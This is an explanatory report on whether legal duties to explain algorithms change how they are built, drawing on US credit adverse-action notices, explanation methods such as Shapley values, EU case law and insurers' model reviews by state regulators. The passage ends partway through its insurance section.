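# Duties to explain an algorithm before launch, and whether they change what gets built

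## What a duty to explain before launch is, and what it could change

Some laws and supervisory rules require an organisation to be able to explain an algorithm before relying on it. US lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit, US insurers file the models behind their prices with state regulators, and some governments describe their own algorithms in public registers. One hope is that people will build differently if they know they will have to explain the result. As O'Shaughnessy recounts in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023), the US Senate argued in 1976 that having to explain their decisions would discourage creditors from discriminating. Organisations might instead build the same algorithms they would have built without the duty, and only document them more.

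A test in Spain shows that a lender may have to choose between a more accurate model and one it can explain. In 2021 the credit bureau Equifax applied to join a regulatory sandbox, in which firms try out products on real data under official supervision, in this case the Bank of Spain's. Sabadell, a large Spanish bank, supplied three years of records on consumer loans, and Equifax trained several models to predict who would default within twelve months. It compared them with logistic regression, the simple statistical model that lenders have used for decades. According to Equifax's *NeuroDecision Technology and xAI for Credit Risk Management* (2023), the machine-learning method XGBoost performed 3.5% better than logistic regression on loans from a later period. But in some cases XGBoost gave a person a higher score for more days in default, which no lender could sensibly explain to a customer.

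Equifax also trained models under a monotonic constraint, where each input can push the score in only one direction. XGBoost's gain fell to 2.6%. Equifax's own constrained neural network, NeuroDecision, gained 2.0%, slightly more than the 1.9% gain of an unconstrained network. The constraint therefore removed about a quarter of XGBoost's advantage and none of the neural network's. Equifax attributed the small gains to a strong baseline and to data in which the most important relationships were close to linear. Small gains can still matter to applicants. Equifax, which sells NeuroDecision, calculated that the model would cut the rate of refusals by 25% while keeping risk at a level the bank accepts.

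### Who receives the explanation, when, and what happens without it

An explanation duty is a legal or supervisory requirement to be able to say how a system works or why it reached a decision. In *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) call an explanation of the whole model "global" and an explanation of one output "local". Developers, validators and regulators mostly need global explanations, while a customer who wants to know why a bank turned her down needs a local one.

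Many duties to explain are owed to the person affected. A US lender that refuses credit or worsens the terms must send an adverse-action notice stating its main reasons. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act of 2019 requires an earlier and more general explanation. Before the interview, the company must tell job applicants how the software works and what types of characteristics it evaluates.

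In a rate filing, a US insurer gives a regulator the documents that justify its prices, including any predictive model behind them. NAIC's *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2020), draft guidance from the association of state insurance regulators, advises reviewers to clearly understand the model's data, assumptions and variables, and to check how the insurer could explain a changed premium to an individual customer. An Idaho law instead requires transparency to the public about the models and data behind pretrial risk assessments, the scores that help courts decide whether to hold a defendant before trial.

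The recipient of the explanation can also be inside the organisation. US bank regulators' 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, recommends that staff who did not build a model validate it by analysing, documenting and monitoring its soundness, its limitations and the relevance of its data. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge" at every stage of a model's development and use, meaning criticism from independent teams with enough influence to get changes made. A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, is closely related to these duties.

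The duties also differ in when they apply. The Illinois explanation comes before the software assesses anyone, while the credit notice follows each refusal. NAIC notes that a state may review an insurer's model when it approves a rating plan or later, when it examines the company's conduct.

The rules differ most in what happens when an explanation is missing. Suppose a bank buys a model from a vendor and cannot see inside it. This is a common problem. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by British regulators in which half the firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI technologies they used, because third parties had supplied the models. Only the standards of the United Arab Emirates' central bank make this a reason not to use the model, since a firm must not consider such a model fit for purpose. Japanese guidance allows the firm to validate the model on the best available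 information. The US guidance of 2011 lets a bank rely more on sensitivity analysis, which tests how outputs move when inputs change, and on comparison with other models.

### How a duty owed afterwards can bind beforehand

Before launch, a lender has to be able to explain its model's refusals, even though it owes an explanation only after refusing someone. It knows the model will refuse people, perhaps within minutes of going live. If it cannot get specific and accurate reasons from the model, the first refusal will put it in breach.

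The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that enforces the credit rules, drew this conclusion in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). It wrote that the rules do not permit creditors to use complex algorithms if doing so means they cannot give specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model was no defence. The agency withdrew the document, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022), in May 2025, which removed its interpretation but left the statute in place.

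Banks still plan for the notice when they develop a model. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) grew out of discussions among large US banks. In this framework, lenders choose an explanation method during model development. They then generate sample notices, review them with compliance or legal staff, and adjust the model or the explanation method before final implementation.

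How much such a duty constrains developers depends on how exact the explanation has to be. Some models will fail if the reasons given must match what the model actually did, but if the law accepts any plausible sentence, every model will pass and developers will have no reason to change anything.

### Models people can read, and models that need an explainer

An interpretable model is one simple or constrained enough that people can read its workings directly. An example is a small decision tree under which a lender refuses a loan if the applicant missed a payment in the past year and owes more than 40% of annual income. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a theory that people can follow only about seven rules or branching points, so a large enough tree stops being readable.

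A generalised linear model (GLM) adds up weighted inputs and passes the sum through a fixed function. It is written g(μ) = Xβ, where μ is the expected outcome, X the inputs, β their weights and g the "link" between the two sides. With a logarithmic link, the sum becomes a product, so a base premium of $400, multiplied by 1.5 for a young driver and 1.2 for a city address, comes to $720. Logistic regression is a GLM for yes-or-no outcomes such as default. GLMs are now considered the readable option, but NAIC's 2020 draft described them as harder to interpret than the one-variable methods that came before, and hard to explain to a consumer.

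Gradient-boosted trees sum many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. XGBoost, the most accurate method in the Spanish test, works this way. One tree might subtract 20 points for a missed payment, the next might add 5 if the account is rarely active, and so on through a thousand more. A person can read any one of these trees but can't follow how they all combine to produce a score.

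A post hoc explanation is an account of a complex model's output, produced by a separate method after the model is built. The best-known methods estimate Shapley values. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution to the output over every order in which the inputs could be added. Suppose a missed payment alone lowers a score by 40 points, high debt alone lowers it by 10, and both together lower it by 70. The missed payment contributes 40 if it is added first and 60 if it is added second, which averages to 50. High debt contributes 10 or 30, which averages to 20. The two averages add up to the full 70, and a lender could list the missed payment as the main reason. A counterfactual explanation is simpler to state. For example, the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000.

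The key terms have no settled definitions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "interpretability" for how a model arrives at an output and "explainability" for why it produced that output. They note that the US standards institute NIST defines the two terms nearly the other way round.

### What an organisation can do about a duty

An organisation with a complex model and a duty to explain it has five broad responses. Only some of them alter the system.

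| Response | What changes in the system | Effect on design? |
|---|---|---|
| Build a simpler or constrained model | The algorithm, its inputs or the relationships it may learn | Yes, if the duty was the reason |
| Keep the complex model and add an explainer | Nothing, unless the explainer exposes a fault that developers then fix | Not by itself |
| Use the complex model only where no duty applies | Where it runs | Yes, for the use it was kept out of |
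| Do not launch | Whether it runs at all | Yes, if the duty was the reason |
| Change only the paperwork | Nothing | No |

Credit scoring offers examples of models kept simple so that they could be explained. McBurnett (2019), in *Predictive Models with Explanatory Concepts*, wrote that the industry had read the regulations as requiring explanatory modelling techniques and so built logistic regressions. When Equifax (2018) launched NeuroDecision, it said the main past obstacle to using neural networks in credit scoring was the regulatory requirement to explain outcomes. FICO's *Making Interpretable Neural Networks More Explainable* (2025), slides from the largest US credit-score company, sets two conditions for moving from scorecards to neural networks: people must understand the features the network forms internally, and each score should come with no more than three or four reasons.

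FinRegLab reports that most lenders both constrain their models to make them simpler and use post hoc tools to explain them, though the mix varies widely among lenders. Some set a firm limit on complexity, while others test how much each constraint improves explainability and reduces accuracy.

Firms can move the complex model elsewhere in subtle ways. In 2018 CIO Dive reported that FICO used AI to sort customers into similar groups and then built scorecards that were easier to explain. International guidance for insurance supervisors, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise, similarly suggests that an insurer could use complex systems only to challenge and fine-tune its traditional models. US financial firms also adopted machine learning for fraud detection well before banks adopted it for lending decisions. FinRegLab attributes the lag to both regulatory and technical considerations,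 so the notice duty can explain only part of it.

A decision not to launch is the hardest effect to detect because there is no system to inspect. For example, FinRegLab reports that banks do not widely use generative AI for lending decisions because they doubt they can manage its risks. Difficulty explaining those decisions may be one of the risks, but FinRegLab does not single it out.

The paperwork-only response has the best experimental evidence. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 194 graduate students, most of whom had some industry or research experience. The students had to follow a stated policy in writing explanations for users of a model that screens eye images for diabetic retinopathy, a cause of blindness. In the first experiment, with 124 students, the policy's length and stated purpose made almost no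 difference. In the second, with 70, teachers graded compliance. More students then met most of the requirements, but the explanations stayed about as hard to follow. The researchers judged 88% of all solutions likely to be inscrutable without machine-learning expertise. Grading did lead more students to describe how the system fitted into its wider use, because the policy made them write about harms and how to report them.

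However, the students received a finished model to explain, so the experiment could show a change in documents but not in design. They also lacked the specialists and legal advice that a medical-device company would have.

### What would count as an effect on design

An effect on design is a change in the system itself, or in whether it is launched, that would not have happened without the duty. Such an effect is hard to establish. It is easy to observe that a bank uses logistic regression, for example, but attributing that choice to the duty requires knowing what the bank would have used otherwise.

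Changing a single input counts as a change in what gets built, even if the algorithm stays the same. O'Shaughnessy quotes an officer of one creditor who said that notices force developers to ask whether they are comfortable "telling the world" that they rely on a given variable. A team might drop the variable for that reason. FinRegLab describes another such change, in which a lender splits one input into two so that its notices can give "too few credit lines" or "too many" as the reason. Extra review meetings count only if they lead to a different model or stop a launch.

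Several other causes can produce the same simple model:

- **Accuracy.** Banks favour models with fewer inputs partly because they fear overfitting, where a model learns the quirks of its training data and does worse on new cases. Where relationships are nearly linear, as in the Sabadell data, a complex model has little to offer anyway.
- **Other regulation.** Anti-discrimination law, capital rules and supervision of model risk all bear on the same choice.
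- **Staff and computing.** A complex model needs people who can build it, people who can challenge it, and machines to run it.
- **Habit.** Lenders and examiners know the old methods so well, FinRegLab observes, that they may overlook how opaque some of the choices inside them are.

The monotonic constraint in the Spanish test illustrates the difficulty. It makes a model easier to explain, but few lenders would want a score that rewards default even if no law required them to explain it. Comparing groups of firms can help separate causes. FinRegLab reports that nonbank lenders may be more likely than banks to adopt models with thousands of inputs. Both must send adverse-action notices, so that duty alone cannot explain the difference. Closer supervision of banks is a likelier explanation, along with differences in resources and habits. Other causes can also hide a duty's effect. If a duty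 holds complexity down while competition for accuracy pushes it up, an outsider who sees no net change would wrongly conclude that the duty did nothing.

The best evidence on whether these duties change what gets built would be a natural experiment, in which a legislature imposes or lifts a duty in one place but not in a similar one, and researchers compare the models in use before and after. The CFPB's 2025 withdrawal is a poor natural experiment because the underlying law stayed in force. Controlled experiments are the next best evidence. Their setting is artificial, but they isolate the cause well, provided the participants are free to change the model.

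Dated records of particular systems, such as a regulator's objection followed by a revised rate filing, rank below these. Such a record can show that a duty changed one model, but not how often this happens, and many records are confidential.

Modelled estimates rank lower for this purpose because they calculate what a firm would do or lose under stated assumptions. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) compares a lender confined to simple models with one whose complex model must pass a check using an explanation tool. *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (2025) estimates how the right to explanation in EU data protection law would affect one firm's customer targeting. Neither study reports a firm changing its system in response to a duty.

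Practitioners' statements come last because, although the people who build these systems know things that outsiders don't, many have a product to sell. In PYMNTS's *Equifax Uses Deep Neural Machine Learning To Improve Credit Scoring*, an Equifax executive said that the company's interpretable neural network had improved predictive models by as much as 15%. In the Spanish sandbox, the gain was 2.0%, though on different data and perhaps by a different measure. Secondary accounts need the same care. O'Shaughnessy writes that the credit rules have "strongly shaped" the use of algorithms in lending, but his explanation is that they make creditors more cautious, "potentially" leading them to favour interpretable models. A statement deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interest, or when it matches a dated change in a model that someone else can check.

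## Credit: how a duty to give reasons affects the design of scoring models

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since 1976, when Congress added the requirement to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the federal law against discrimination in lending. That is long enough for any effect on model design to show. How much the duty could shape a model depends on what a lender has to tell the applicant.

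### What triggers a notice

Regulation B, the rule that implements ECOA, covers both consumer and business credit. A lender takes adverse action when it refuses an application, refuses the amount or terms requested, closes an account, worsens an account's terms or declines a request for a higher credit limit. Once the lender has all the information it normally considers, it has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision, according to CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the notice rule. It can state its reasons in that notice or tell the applicant how to get them.

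The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) adds a second notice requirement, which depends on where the lender got its information. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*, a lender must give this notice if it relied even partly on a credit report, on information about the person's creditworthiness from another third party, or on information from a corporate affiliate. If it used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four "key factors" that lowered it, or up to five if one of them is the number of inquiries on the person's credit report.

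The two laws can require different reasons. A bank might buy a score from a credit bureau and combine it with the applicant's income in its own model. The FCRA factors explain the bureau's score, which may be low because the applicant's cards are close to their limits. The ECOA reasons have to explain the bank's decision, in which low income may have mattered more. Under the commentary, disclosing the FCRA factors does not satisfy ECOA, so the bank can't rely on the bureau alone for its explanation.

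### How specific the reasons must be

Regulation B requires lenders to give specific reasons that accurately describe the factors they considered or scored. A lender cannot simply write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. It must disclose every principal reason, even if the applicant can't see what that reason has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary gives the example of "age of automobile". If one fact, such as a bankruptcy, leads to automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact. If a lender first scores an application and then has an employee review it, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed.

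The rule requires much less explanation. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. Notices therefore list inputs without explaining how the model combined them. This affects design because a lender can comply using a model that nobody can follow from start to finish, as long as the lender can reliably identify which inputs counted most against each applicant.

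Regulation B sets no maximum number of reasons, but according to the commentary, more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. FinRegLab describes the concern as information overload. In practice, it is much harder to give a useful explanation in four reasons with a large model than with a small one. Suppose an applicant falls 60 points below the benchmark on a scorecard with eight inputs, and four of those inputs account for 50 of the points. Four reasons would explain most of her shortfall. If she falls 60 points short on a model with 300 inputs, none of which accounts for more than 3 points, the four largest explain 12 points at most, so an accurate notice would be nearly useless to her.

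Lenders can respond by combining related inputs in the notice, which does not change the model. For example, a lender might merge current delinquencies with those of the past six months and report "recent delinquencies". This can change which reason comes first. If six delinquency inputs each lower a score by 6 points and high card balances lower it by 20, balances come first in an ungrouped list, but delinquencies come first in a grouped one, with a total of 36. FinRegLab reports that lenders disagree about how much to group inputs, partly because they interpret the law's specificity requirement differently.

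### Which applicants to compare with

An applicant loses points on a factor only in comparison with other people. The CFPB's commentary describes two acceptable comparison groups: applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and all applicants. In either case, the lender identifies the factors on which the refused applicant fell furthest below the group's average.

The choice of comparison group can change the main reason given for a denial, even on a simple scorecard. Suppose a rejected applicant scores 10 points for length of credit history and 25 for card balances. Applicants who just passed averaged 30 and 40, so she trails them by 20 points on history and 15 on balances, and history is the main reason. All applicants together averaged 35 and 60. She trails them by 25 and 35, which makes balances the main reason. The lender may use either group, or any other method that produces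 substantially similar results.

Both comparisons assume that the model assigns points to each factor separately. Gradient-boosted trees do not, so a lender that uses them has to calculate each factor's contribution another way. FinRegLab notes that neither statute prescribes a method.

### Where the law stands in December 2026

The CFPB issued two circulars applying these rules to complex models, but neither is still in force. The 2022 circular barred lenders from using algorithms that left them unable to give accurate reasons. In a footnote, the CFPB warned that post hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may not be possible with less interpretable models. Strict enforcement of that footnote could have pushed lenders towards simpler models.

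The CFPB released the second circular, *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), in September 2023. The agency concluded that lenders using AI could not rely on the checklist of reasons in its sample forms when those reasons did not fit (CFPB, 2024).

The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 through a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, counted 67 guidance documents withdrawn that day and advises lawyers on how to keep using them in court (NCLC, 2025). The agency gave general reasons for the whole batch, saying that it wanted to issue guidance only where guidance was necessary and reduced compliance burdens, that it was cutting back enforcement, and that it saw no strong case that anyone had relied on non-binding documents. It did not single out either credit circular as legally wrong. It described the withdrawal as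 "not necessarily final", but CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* still lists both.

Lenders' obligations changed less than this suggests. The accuracy requirement comes from Regulation B and its commentary, and the rule against ticking the closest reason on the sample form comes from an appendix to the regulation. The withdrawal changed none of these. But lenders no longer face an agency that has said in writing that these requirements rule out some models and that intends to enforce that reading. A lender's lawyers could still reach the same conclusion on their own.

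The CFPB then amended Regulation B itself, in a rule of 22 April 2026 that took effect on 21 July. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, describes three changes. The most important for modelling is the end of disparate-impact liability under the regulation. Previously, a lender could be liable for using a neutral-looking criterion that disproportionately hurt a protected group, unless the criterion met a business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

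NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* confirms that the CFPB's rule left adverse-action notices unchanged. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued in Washington, DC, to overturn the rule. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit on 29 October 2026. Because the rule did not alter the notice requirement, the duty to give reasons should remain whichever side wins.

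The rule could still affect models indirectly. Disparate-impact law gave lenders a separate reason to question each input and look for less harmful alternatives. Cooley points out that state laws and the Fair Housing Act may still impose disparate-impact liability, so some of that pressure remains. But if lenders start using different inputs after July 2026, researchers will struggle to separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the weaker guidance on notices. The CFPB lacked the data to quantify how much the rule would reduce lenders' burdens, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office.

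In May 2026 the CFPB removed a possible source of evidence when it dropped reasons for denial from the data that small-business lenders must report (*12 CFR Part 1002*). Businesses that are denied credit still have a right to reasons, but outsiders can't use those reports to compare the reasons different lenders give.

### The European Union asks how the data counted

EU law requires more than a list of factors. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes how an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract worth ten euros a month. An automated assessment by the credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit standing as too low, and CK wanted to know how. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitled her to meaningful information about the logic involved, and an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet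 had not given it to her.

On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a company in this position must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied". The description must let the person understand which of her data the company used and how. Handing over the algorithm or listing every step of the computation does not achieve this.

A US lender could write only "length of residence", whereas CK was entitled to learn how such a fact counted. A fact's effect is harder to explain when the model combines its inputs, because it then depends on the other facts. The ruling does not forbid complex models, though, and a company might comply by better describing the model it already has. SmarterArticles cites a legal scholar in Poland who calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction".

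From 1 January 2027, Colorado will go beyond the federal notice in a different way. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that banks will have to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan or a new account, and let them correct mistakes. This should help people find errors in their records, but it would not tell them which data mattered most.

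### One refusal, two lists of reasons

Picking the reasons that mattered most is difficult when a model's inputs interact. Suppose a lender's model lowers an applicant's score for a recent missed payment, high card balances and a short credit history. A missed payment alone lowers the score by 30 points and high balances alone lower it by 10, but together they lower it by 60, because a missed payment is a worse sign in someone who already owes a lot. A short history always lowers it by 25. An applicant with all three problems loses 85 points.

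Together, A and B lower the score by 20 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and a lender has to decide which of them to attribute the extra 20 to. Shapley values split it evenly. A lowers the score by 30 points if it is counted before B and by 50 if it is counted after, for an average of 40. B lowers it by 10 or 30, for an average of 20. C stays at 25, which makes it the second reason.

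A lender could instead remove each factor from the full set and see how many points the applicant gets back. Without A she would lose 35 points rather than 85, so A counts for 50. Without B she would lose 55, so B counts for 30. C again counts for 25, so B is the second reason by this method.

| Factor | Shapley value | Points regained if only this factor is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment (A) | 40 | 50 |
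| High balances (B) | 20 | 30 |
| Short history (C) | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 85 | 105 |

If the notice has room for all three reasons, the disagreement hardly matters. But when a model has hundreds of inputs and the notice lists only four reasons, the choice of method can determine which ones the applicant sees. Suppose the lender in this case gives only two reasons, and the applicant missed the pass mark by 28 points. Paying down her cards would add 30 points, enough for approval, while a longer credit history would add only 25. A notice based on Shapley values would list the missed payment and the short history but omit the card balances.

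The figures from removal add up to 105 points, although the applicant lost only 85, because removal counts the extra 20 twice. Shapley values always add up to the actual loss, so a lender can also sum them for a group of related inputs.

Both methods describe the same model correctly, and US law does not require either one. FinRegLab reports that lenders have increasingly moved to Shapley values, though its earlier research with Stanford economists found that explanation tools vary in how reliably they identify the inputs that matter. A lender can therefore keep the interaction between A and B and meet its duty by sending notices based on a method it can defend, without having to build a simpler model.

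### Constraints that make reasons easier to state

A developer can remove the disagreement by preventing the model from combining A and B, so that it deducts a fixed number of points for each, perhaps 35 for A and 15 for B. Both methods then give the same figures and the same order, with A first, C second and B third. This makes the model somewhat less accurate. A person with only a missed payment loses 35 points instead of 30, which is too harsh on the safer borrower, and a person with both problems loses 50 instead of 60, which is too lenient on the riskier one.

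With gradient-boosted trees, the developer can prevent interactions between inputs by limiting each tree to one split, so that no tree combines two inputs. Deeper trees allow more interaction and make the order of reasons depend more on the method used to calculate them. FinRegLab reports that lenders using neural networks may limit how many inputs can contribute to any one "latent feature", a combination of inputs that the network learns in training.

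A monotonic constraint makes the direction of a reason clear. FinRegLab gives the example of credit utilisation, the share of available credit that a person is using. People with average utilisation may be safer than both those who almost never borrow and those who have nearly reached their limits. If the model reflects this and the notice lists only "credit utilisation", someone marked down for hardly using her cards may decide to use them even less. Under a monotonic constraint, higher utilisation can only lower the score, so the reason can only mean that utilisation was too high. The model then can't penalise people for using too little credit, even if the data show that they default more often. Some lenders accept exceptions to the constraint where a relationship is particularly strong and intuitive.

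The model in the example above already meets a monotonic constraint, because A, B and C only ever lower the score. The two methods still give different second reasons, so the constraint does not settle the order. To settle it, the developer has to limit interactions between variables.

Regulation B does not strictly require either kind of constraint, because a lender need not state a direction and may choose among methods of ranking. Lenders that add them may want to make their notices more useful or to avoid objections from examiners. According to FinRegLab, examiners are likely to object to a reason so vague that the recipient would struggle to tell whether the lender had made an error. Lenders may also want a better-behaved model, as in the Spanish test, so a constraint is weak evidence that the notice duty led the lender to add it.

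### What banks say about the models they build

FinRegLab's April 2026 framework describes how lenders make these choices. It came out of a working group under Project REACh, a programme of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. FinRegLab co-chaired the group and led the drafting. The participants were banks, and the framework reflects the experience of large banks that build and manage machine-learning models in-house.

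Most lenders combine limits on complexity with post hoc tools, and the mix depends partly on their computing capacity, compliance staff and technical expertise. Some companies that sell credit scores also have policies that severely limit complexity. Some models, perhaps more often those of nonbanks, use thousands of inputs, while others use dozens or hundreds, which developers may have picked from a much larger initial set.

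The framework contains some direct testimony that the notice duty changes models. When lenders decide whether to include a variable, they may consider the notice and whether the variable's definition is easy to explain. However, FinRegLab describes statistical selection as a primary determinant of how many inputs a model has. The notice probably matters most when two inputs predict about equally well and one is easier to explain.

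The duty to give reasons may have had an earlier effect on traditional logistic regression models. Developers usually avoid inputs that closely track one another, which are common in credit data, because they make it unclear how much each input contributes. FinRegLab describes the result as a tension between regulatory transparency and predictive accuracy, which suggests that lenders gave up some accuracy to know how much each variable contributed. But statisticians in other fields also avoid closely related inputs, because they make the estimated weights unstable, so the regulation may only have reinforced an existing habit.

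In other cases the duty changed only the explanation. Some companies initially explained a machine-learning model by building a second, linear model to imitate it and taking their reasons from the imitation. Practitioners now widely accept that this method gives inaccurate reasons, and FinRegLab advises lenders not to use it for notices. Replacing the imitation model with Shapley values took work, but a lender could do it without changing how it scored applicants.

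All of this evidence comes from the banks' own descriptions of their practices in discussions, which the framework reports in phrases such as "some lenders" and "most lenders". Taking part did not mean endorsing every technique in the document. One aim of the framework was to help agency staff understand how lenders use machine learning responsibly, so banks that wanted examiners to accept complex models had reason to stress how carefully they controlled them. The evidence for the comparison with nonbanks is weaker still, because it comes from a group of banks.

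According to the framework, lenders often document the variables in a traditional model well, but they generally don't document the ones they left out, and they seldom evaluate more than a few alternative models thoroughly. This admission is more persuasive because it is unflattering to the industry. If a developer drops a variable because it would look bad in a notice, there may be no record of it, so outsiders could miss this kind of effect even if it were common.

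### Supervision, overfitting and cost

Bank supervision is the strongest alternative explanation for the use of simple models, because it could explain the gap between banks and nonbanks, which the notice duty cannot. In their guidance, supervisors expect banks to show that their models are conceptually sound.

A comparison inside banks points the other way, because machine learning came to lending later than to fraud detection. The same guidance covers both kinds of model, so it can't easily explain the delay by itself. The notice duty may account for some of it, since a bank that refuses a loan owes an adverse-action notice, while one that blocks a suspicious card payment generally doesn't. Anti-discrimination law, which also bears more heavily on lending, may have contributed too, and fraud detection may have had more to gain from the new methods.

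OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, gives examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of AI, which the agency now calls "super intelligence". The framework covers credit decisions but sets no new expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A bank may classify a system's risk by its potential consequences, autonomy and degree of human oversight rather than its technical sophistication. That gives banks less reason to choose a simple model just to satisfy an examiner. Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the framework does not address the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

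Fear of overfitting would lead banks to use fewer inputs even if they owed nobody an explanation. The danger is greatest when a model has almost as many inputs as observations. Even a lender with millions of records can face this problem, because defaults are rare and a small group of borrowers may include very few of them. But developers can use established machine-learning methods to limit overfitting without discarding inputs by hand. Overfitting also gives them no reason to choose the variable that is easier to explain when two are equally predictive.

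Cost explains more, because every additional input needs quality checks during development and after launch, and banks with old computer systems may have to recode a model by hand before they can run it. A variable that adds almost no accuracy may not be worth the expense. But the duty to give reasons adds to that cost, since someone has to work out which reason each new input belongs under, and compliance staff may have to test the wording. When a bank calls an input too expensive, the cost of explaining it may be part of the reason.

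Changes in the gap between banks and nonbanks could help test these explanations, because federal supervisors have begun to change how they examine AI while the notice duty has stayed the same. If banks' models grow as large as nonbanks' over the next few years, supervision was probably the main restraint. If they stay small, overfitting and cost become more likely explanations.

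## Insurance: pricing models that regulators review

US insurers have to explain their pricing models to state officials, who can ask for more evidence and in many states can block new prices. Applicants who are refused loans also get an explanation from US lenders, but few know enough about modelling to challenge it. If a duty to explain leads companies to build simpler models, insurance pricing is one of the most likely places to find the effect.

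### How a rate filing works

The states regulate insurance, and nearly all of them apply the same three-part test to prices. Rates must not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory, according to *U.S. Homeowners Insurance Rate Regulation* (2026), a draft paper from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Excessive rates give the insurer unreasonably high profits, and inadequate rates fail to cover its expected claims and expenses. Rates are unfairly discriminatory if similar customers pay different prices without an actuarial or other justification. The last requirement matters most for predictive models because insurers build these models to charge people different prices.

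States differ on when an insurer must file. The examples below come from NAIC's *Rate Filing Methods for Property/Casualty Insurance, Workers' Compensation, Title* (2025).

| System | When the insurer may use new rates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | After the regulator approves them, or after a deadline passes without a refusal | Personal car insurance in Pennsylvania |
| File and use | After filing, sometimes with a waiting period; the regulator can still disapprove them later | Personal insurance in Nevada |
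| Use and file | Immediately, if the insurer files within a set period | Car and home insurance in Illinois (10 days) |
| No file | Immediately, but the insurer must keep records and produce them on request | Property and casualty insurance in Wyoming, if the market is competitive |

Only prior approval requires an insurer to wait for the regulator's decision before launch. But an insurer in Illinois has ten days after launch to file, which is too little time to rebuild a model, so it must prepare most of its documentation before launch.

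A home insurance premium covers expected claims, the cost of handling them, other expenses and a margin for profit and contingencies. The insurer adjusts the price with rating factors such as location and type of roof. It has to support each factor with analysis showing that expected losses vary with it. Clay tile roofs resist fire better than shingle roofs, so homes with them usually have lower premiums. If a model produced the factors, the insurer has to support the model too.

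A dissatisfied reviewer sends the insurer an objection, and the insurer responds with an explanation, more data or a revised filing. This can go on for several rounds. The NAIC notes that regulators can challenge a rate, require revisions or reject the filing. After the rates take effect, examiners can check that the insurer is charging what it filed, and can order refunds or impose fines.

Insurers also owe some explanations to customers. Statutes in some states entitle people to reasons for an adverse underwriting decision, such as a refusal to sell or renew a policy, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act's notice rules apply to insurers that rely on credit reports.

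### What reviewers ask about a model

Many state insurance departments had no actuaries on staff in 2020, or little money to hire outside ones, according to the white paper NAIC drafted that year. The paper gave reviewers best practices and, in an appendix, a long list of "information elements" they might request, with comments on why each mattered. NAIC based the list on GLMs in car and home insurance because many regulators already knew those filings well. It intended the best practices as guidance rather than a standard that every filing must meet.

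NAIC's *Appendix B-Trees* (2022) adapts the list to gradient-boosted trees and random forests. A random forest is a model that combines many decision trees, each built on a different sample of the data. NAIC ranks every item by its importance to the review:

- **Level 1** items are necessary to begin a review. They include the type of model, the sources of its data and how the insurer handled missing values.
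- **Level 2** items are necessary for all but the most basic models. An insurer that used countrywide data, for instance, has to explain why they suit the state where it is filing.
- **Level 3** items are for concerns that the first two levels did not resolve. One is whether the same variable enters the price twice, once directly and once through another score.
- **Level 4** items are for serious concerns that the rates may break the three-part test. A reviewer might ask for the data before and after the insurer cleaned them.

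The NAIC estimates that insurers should already have internal documents covering more than half of the items, so for those they would only have to send the regulator existing paperwork. About a quarter of the items need a little new analysis, and another quarter need more.

One Level 1 item requires the insurer to say why its type of model is appropriate for the model's role, which could affect which model it builds. NAIC tells reviewers that the best actuarial practice is to keep models as "parsimonious" as possible, adding a variable only if it contributes significant predictive power. But NAIC does not treat trees as inferior to GLMs, and points out that trees handle two overlapping variables better because each tree can split on one and ignore the other.

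NAIC turned this guidance into checklists in its Model Review Manual. NAIC's *Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force Virtual Meeting* (2025) records that a task force of state regulators adopted the manual on 4 November 2025. The checklists cover GLMs, penalised regression (a relative of the GLM that shrinks weights to limit overfitting), tree-based models and neural networks. Each separates essential information from information that reviewers only sometimes need. The essential items differ by model:

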